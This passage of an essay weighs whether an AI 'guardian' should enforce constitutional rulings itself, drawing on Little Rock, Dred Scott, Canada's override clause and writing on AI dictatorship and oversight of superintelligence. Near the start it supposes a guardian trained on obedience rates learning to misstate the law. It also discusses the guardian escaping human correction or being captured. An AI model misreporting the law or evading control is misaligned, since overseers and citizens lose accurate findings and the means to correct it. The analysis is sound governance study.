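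Developers could accidentally produce the second kind of guardian. If they trained it partly on how often officials obeyed, it could learn to misstate the law whenever the government seemed determined to disobey. It would be safer if the guardian published an honest finding on all 100 measures and someone else decided which ones to contest. The 30 findings without orders would have no more immediate effect than Roberts's remark about the ballroom, but voters and later governments could use them.

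### Troops at Central High

In September 1957 the federal government enforced school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, without local support. Nine Black students were due to enter Central High School under a plan that a federal court had approved, but Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep them out. He withdrew the Guard after a federal judge ordered him to stop interfering. A mob then gathered at the school, and the police took the students away for their safety. On 24 September President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Arkansas Guard and sent in about a thousand soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division, who escorted the nine students inside the next day.

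The troops enforced the ruling, which the judges could not do themselves. They held back the crowds and kept the school open to Black students for the rest of the year, and in May 1958 Ernest Green became the first Black student to graduate from Central High. But the troops could not make white students accept their new classmates. Some white students tormented the nine Black students in corridors and classrooms, and the school expelled one of the nine, Minnijean Brown, after she responded to the harassment.

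Political resistance continued after the troops arrived. Arkansas voters re-elected Faubus in 1958. That September, the Supreme Court refused to let the school board postpone desegregation. The court orders forbade officials to run segregated schools, so Faubus closed the city's public high schools rather than let them desegregate. Local voters backed the closure by more than two to one, and the schools stayed shut for the whole school year.

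Local opinion helped reopen the schools. In May 1959 segregationists on the school board tried to dismiss 44 teachers and other employees, and voters removed those board members. A federal court struck down the closure law the next month, and the schools reopened in August with a few Black students.

Progress elsewhere in the South was even slower. About 1 percent of Black children there attended school with white children in 1963–64, according to figures in Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope*. By 1972–73, about 90 percent did. Between those years, Congress tied federal school funding to desegregation, and the courts stopped tolerating delay. Soldiers had been enough to open one school for a year, but changing thousands of schools required money, legislation and cooperative administrators.

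Eisenhower could have withdrawn the soldiers from Little Rock at any time, and no judge could have made him send them back. He told the country that personal opinions about the Supreme Court's decision had no bearing on enforcing it. He also answered to voters across the country, so enforcement that lacked support in Little Rock could draw on support elsewhere. An AI guardian that overruled most of a nation would have no larger electorate to support it.

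### When nobody can refuse

A president could not call off an AI guardian that enforced its own rulings the way Eisenhower could have called off the troops, at least while the guardian controlled its own systems. Judges are less dangerous because they depend on others to enforce their rulings, and such a guardian would lack that restraint. Matthew Hall argues in *Judicial Review as a Limit on Government Domination* (2016) that courts can defy a majority by freeing people from government sanctions, but cannot impose sanctions on their own. He thinks this lets them protect people from government domination without seriously threatening other democratic values.

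Designers could try to keep this limit by giving the guardian power only to block government actions. It could cancel a fine or unlock a cell, but not punish anyone. However, such a guardian could not have escorted the nine students past the mob in Little Rock. Blocking can also do harm. If the guardian wrongly found a pension law unconstitutional, millions of people could be left without an income.

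Officials have sometimes been right to disregard a court. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Congress banned it there anyway in 1862, and that year President Lincoln's attorney general advised that free Black people born in the country were citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment formally settled the citizenship question in 1868. An AI guardian that enforced its own rulings and agreed with the Court would have blocked the 1862 law as soon as it passed.

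People who cannot ignore a ruling have to oppose it in some other way. They can try to amend the constitution, but in the United States that requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block an amendment. If amendment is hopeless, attacking the guardian becomes more attractive. Evasion weakens courts, but it may also give governments less reason to destroy them. Suppose a government gets its way in six out of ten disputes with a court by evading the rulings. Destroying the court would win it only the other four. If the government could not evade the guardian's rulings, it would lose all ten disputes, so a successful attack would gain it two and a half times as much.

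Opponents could also try to control the people who maintain the guardian. Capturing a self-executing guardian would give a party more power than filling a court with its own judges, because the party would not need officials to carry out the rulings.

Andy Hall, a political economist who studies constitutional design, warns about this kind of unchecked power in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), though he writes about AI companies rather than constitutional guardians. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for Claude, but Hall objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. He compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, a tolerant eighteenth-century Prussian king whose successors did not have to be tolerant. Hall thinks a constitution protects people only if it divides power, gives those involved a reason to keep to it, and outlasts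 its founders.

Hall distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship, ruled by a company, a government using AI, or the AI itself. A guardian could lead to any of them, depending on whether its supplier, the ruling party or nobody controlled it. As a first step for Anthropic, he proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay the release of a new system for 90 days. A similar board could examine each update to a guardian. But if the company refused to honor the board's decision, the board would presumably need a court and officials willing to enforce the contract.

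Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether an authority could rightly govern people far less capable than itself. Rost's test has six requirements, and failing any one is enough to rule a proposal out. The authority must be able to justify its power in terms citizens can follow, answer for its actions, and accept correction or shutdown. Citizens must be able to contest what it does. It must act only on problems that lower levels of government cannot handle, and the rest of government must keep working if it fails.

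Rost applies the test to a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, a human override and regular votes on whether to keep it, and assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. The system still fails four of the six requirements in ways that better technology alone would not fix. Rost thinks institutional design might fix two of these failures, by keeping the system's powers from expanding and by not relying on a single system. The other two requirements, public justification and the ability to contest the system's power, would need new political theory.

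Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leaders. By contrast, the argument goes, nearly every check on a superintelligent authority depends on its overseers' ability to judge what it is doing, so if they lack that ability, those checks fail together. A legal right to override the authority is then worth little, because people may not know when to use it or may be unable to make it work.

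Rost's requirements come from democratic theory, so one could object that they were bound to count against a ruler nobody understands. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, and accepts that none passes perfectly. Rost's conclusion is also about superintelligence, and a guardian that only compared tariffs with the statutes behind them might be no harder to oversee than a central bank. It would become harder to oversee as it took on questions whose answers people could not check.

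### Rights that a majority wants to break

The case for a guardian that does not need public support is at least as strong as the case against it, because rights matter most when a majority wants to violate them. Most people in Little Rock who voted on the question chose closed schools over integrated ones, and most Salvadorans supported the president who removed their constitutional judges. A guardian that can act only with public support will fail people who have no other protection.

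Officials also restrain courts unevenly. A government can ignore a ruling against it, but a prisoner cannot ignore a ruling that wrongly upholds his sentence. When the Supreme Court wrongly upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast during the Second World War, in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), officials had no wish to disregard the ruling. The people who run the police and the treasury hold the power to refuse, and they might not use it for the public's benefit. The 110 detainees whom the government released late would have been better off if officials had been unable to delay their release.

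Whether it is good for officials to be able to refuse depends on how often the guardian is right and which rulings they ignore. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it makes 100 rulings against the government, and that officials ignore 20 percent of the correct ones and 50 percent of the mistaken ones:

| Correct rulings out of 100 | Correct rulings ignored | Mistaken rulings ignored |
|---|---|---|
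| 90 | 18 | 5 |
| 60 | 12 | 20 |

If 90 of the rulings are correct, letting officials refuse is worthwhile only if a mistaken ruling does, on average, more than 3.6 times as much harm as ignoring a correct one. If only 60 are correct, letting them refuse is worthwhile even when the two harms are equal. A very accurate guardian should therefore have more freedom to enforce its own rulings, unless its rare mistakes could be catastrophic.

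People who disagree about what the constitution means will also disagree about how many rulings are correct. The Supreme Court majority in *Dred Scott* believed it was defending a slaveholder's constitutional right to his property against Congress. A guardian could therefore promise to protect rights from the majority without settling whose idea of a right it will enforce.

### Returning some control to the public

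A constitution could let a guardian enforce rulings while leaving people some way to stop it. Four remedies differ in who gets the power to intervene and who loses protection:

| Remedy | What the public regains | What protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a ruling takes effect | Time to object, find errors or change the law | Harm continues during the delay |
| Legislative override | The last word, through elected representatives | Unpopular minorities depend on the legislature |
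| Expiry dates | A regular chance to end the arrangement without attacking it | Protection may lapse, and the guardian may rule cautiously before each vote |
| Human execution | Officials who can refuse a terrible ruling | Officials can also ignore or evade good ones |

Delay does the least damage when the harm is reversible, but it also favors whoever acts first. Jouvenal describes how government lawyers promised to notify a judge before work began on a golf course in Washington, then gave abrupt notice and had 400 trees bulldozed over a holiday weekend. A guardian could freeze irreversible acts immediately and allow a waiting period for everything else, but it would then have to decide which acts were irreversible.

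Canada allows a form of legislative override. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights, though not the right to vote. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and voters get an election within that time because no legislature may sit for longer. Quebec has used the clause to protect a 2019 law that bans some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols. An override is better than quiet evasion because the government must openly take responsibility for limiting a right. But it gives little protection to a minority, such as Muslim teachers in Quebec, if most voters approve of the limit.

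Expiry dates could apply to single rulings or to the guardian's whole authority. They answer part of Rost's objection, because people can let a system's powers lapse without understanding it, provided that it loses access to payments and permits on the expiry date. The voting rule determines how easily the guardian's authority can be ended. In a legislature of 100 members, 41 can end it if renewal takes 60 votes, but 41 can preserve it if it continues unless 60 vote to end it. The first rule protects the public from a guardian that has gone wrong, and the second protects minorities from a temporary majority. Under either rule, a government could threaten to end the guardian's authority before a ruling it feared, and anyone able to adjust the guardian might then make it more cautious, just as Clark thinks justices become more cautious.

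Leaving officials to carry out an AI guardian's rulings would let them restrain it as they restrain courts, but it would also allow the kind of disobedience that American judges have faced since 2025. A compromise would let each ruling take effect automatically unless a named official publicly refused within a few days and gave reasons. Officials could still stop a modern *Dred Scott*, but they could no longer block a ruling just by failing to process it. This would turn most evasion into open defiance, which helps only if enough voters object.

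The remedies could also differ by subject. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should mainly protect the democratic process and minorities it shuts out, since voters can correct most other mistakes. A guardian designed on this principle might enforce its own rulings on voter registration, ballot access and the release of jailed opposition candidates, and the legislature could not override them. Human officials would carry out its other rulings. A government could then ignore a ruling on tariffs, but it would find it harder to keep its opponents off the next ballot.
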